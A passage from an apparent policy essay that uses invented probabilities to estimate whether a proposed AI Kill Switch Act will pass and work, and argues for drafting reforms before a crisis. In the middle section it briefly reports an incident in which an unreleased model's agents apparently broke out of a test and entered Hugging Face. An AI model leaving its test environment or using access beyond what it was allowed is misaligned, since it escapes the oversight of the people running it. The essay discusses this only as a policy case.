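Five months without a new law is only weak evidence of failure. Congress took two years to create the FAA after the Grand Canyon collision, and more than a year to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez spill. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of adoption was 40 percent and that a fifth of adopted reforms come within five months. After five months without a law, the chance falls only to 0.32/0.92, or 35 percent. But the break-in has reached the agenda, so the first guess in the chain rises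 from 0.8 to 1. The two changes almost cancel out, and the chain still gives about 7 percent.

The political details are a better reason to revise the estimate. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that President Trump remained opposed to regulation, and any bill would have to survive a presidential veto (Londono, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). Kennedy thought that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections and unlikely in the remaining weeks of the old Congress (Everett and Gold, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026). But Democrats take control of the House in January, and Lieu will be one of their leaders. The bills' supporters still disagree about whether federal rules should replace stricter state laws. If they settle that, a modest bill on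 audits and incident reports looks much more likely to pass than one that creates a power to shut systems down, because the president would have less reason to veto it.

Passing a law would not guarantee that it worked. As introduced, the AI Kill Switch Act might not apply to the July break-in that drew attention to it. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and its definition of an incident leaves out "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast notes that the break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The unreleased model would probably fall outside the bill even if a lawyer argued that the agents had left the test by the time they entered Hugging Face.

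### When to prepare and when not to wait

A low base rate is a reason to prepare proposals early if reforms often fail for lack of preparation. In the invented chain, suppose that a ready and widely understood draft raises the chance of adoption from 0.4 to 0.6. The chance of a lasting reform that works then rises from 7 to 10 percent. Drafting takes little effort compared with the harm that a good AI regulator might prevent, so even three percentage points could justify it. Drafting has to start before the issue gets attention, because attention fades within months and a careful law takes longer than that to write.

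Preparation can also improve the later steps. A firm legal basis and a secure budget might raise the chance of lasting ten years from 0.6 to 0.75, and trials of the inspection method might raise the chance of working from 0.5 to 0.6. Together these would also bring the total to 10 percent, even with the chance of adoption unchanged. Campaigners tend to concentrate on adoption, but the Cyber Safety Review Board might have gained more from a statutory basis than from another supporter.

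Preparation helps much less when the obstacle is opposition. A longer draft would not have saved the biological weapons protocol, and better drafting alone will not overcome a veto. Reformers facing opposition may achieve more by building a coalition, working with the states or using existing laws, while keeping a draft ready for a change of government.

The same low rate is a reason not to rely on a crisis when something useful can be done without one. A plan that depends on a crisis can work only if the crisis happens in time. If the chance of that is 50 percent, the 7 percent chance of success falls to about 3.4 percent. An ordinary campaign with a 4 percent chance of success would be the better choice, even before counting the people the crisis might hurt. The case against waiting is stronger if the first serious AI disaster might be impossible to recover from.

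People who disagree about warning shots often agree that benefiting from one depends on work done beforehand. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* rejects hoping for a disaster, and argues that people will recognise one as a warning only if they already understand what it would mean. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement accepts that warning shots may come, but says that using them requires preparing now. While the AI Kill Switch Act is still in committee, its sponsors could prepare by extending its definition of an incident to accidents that begin in testing.
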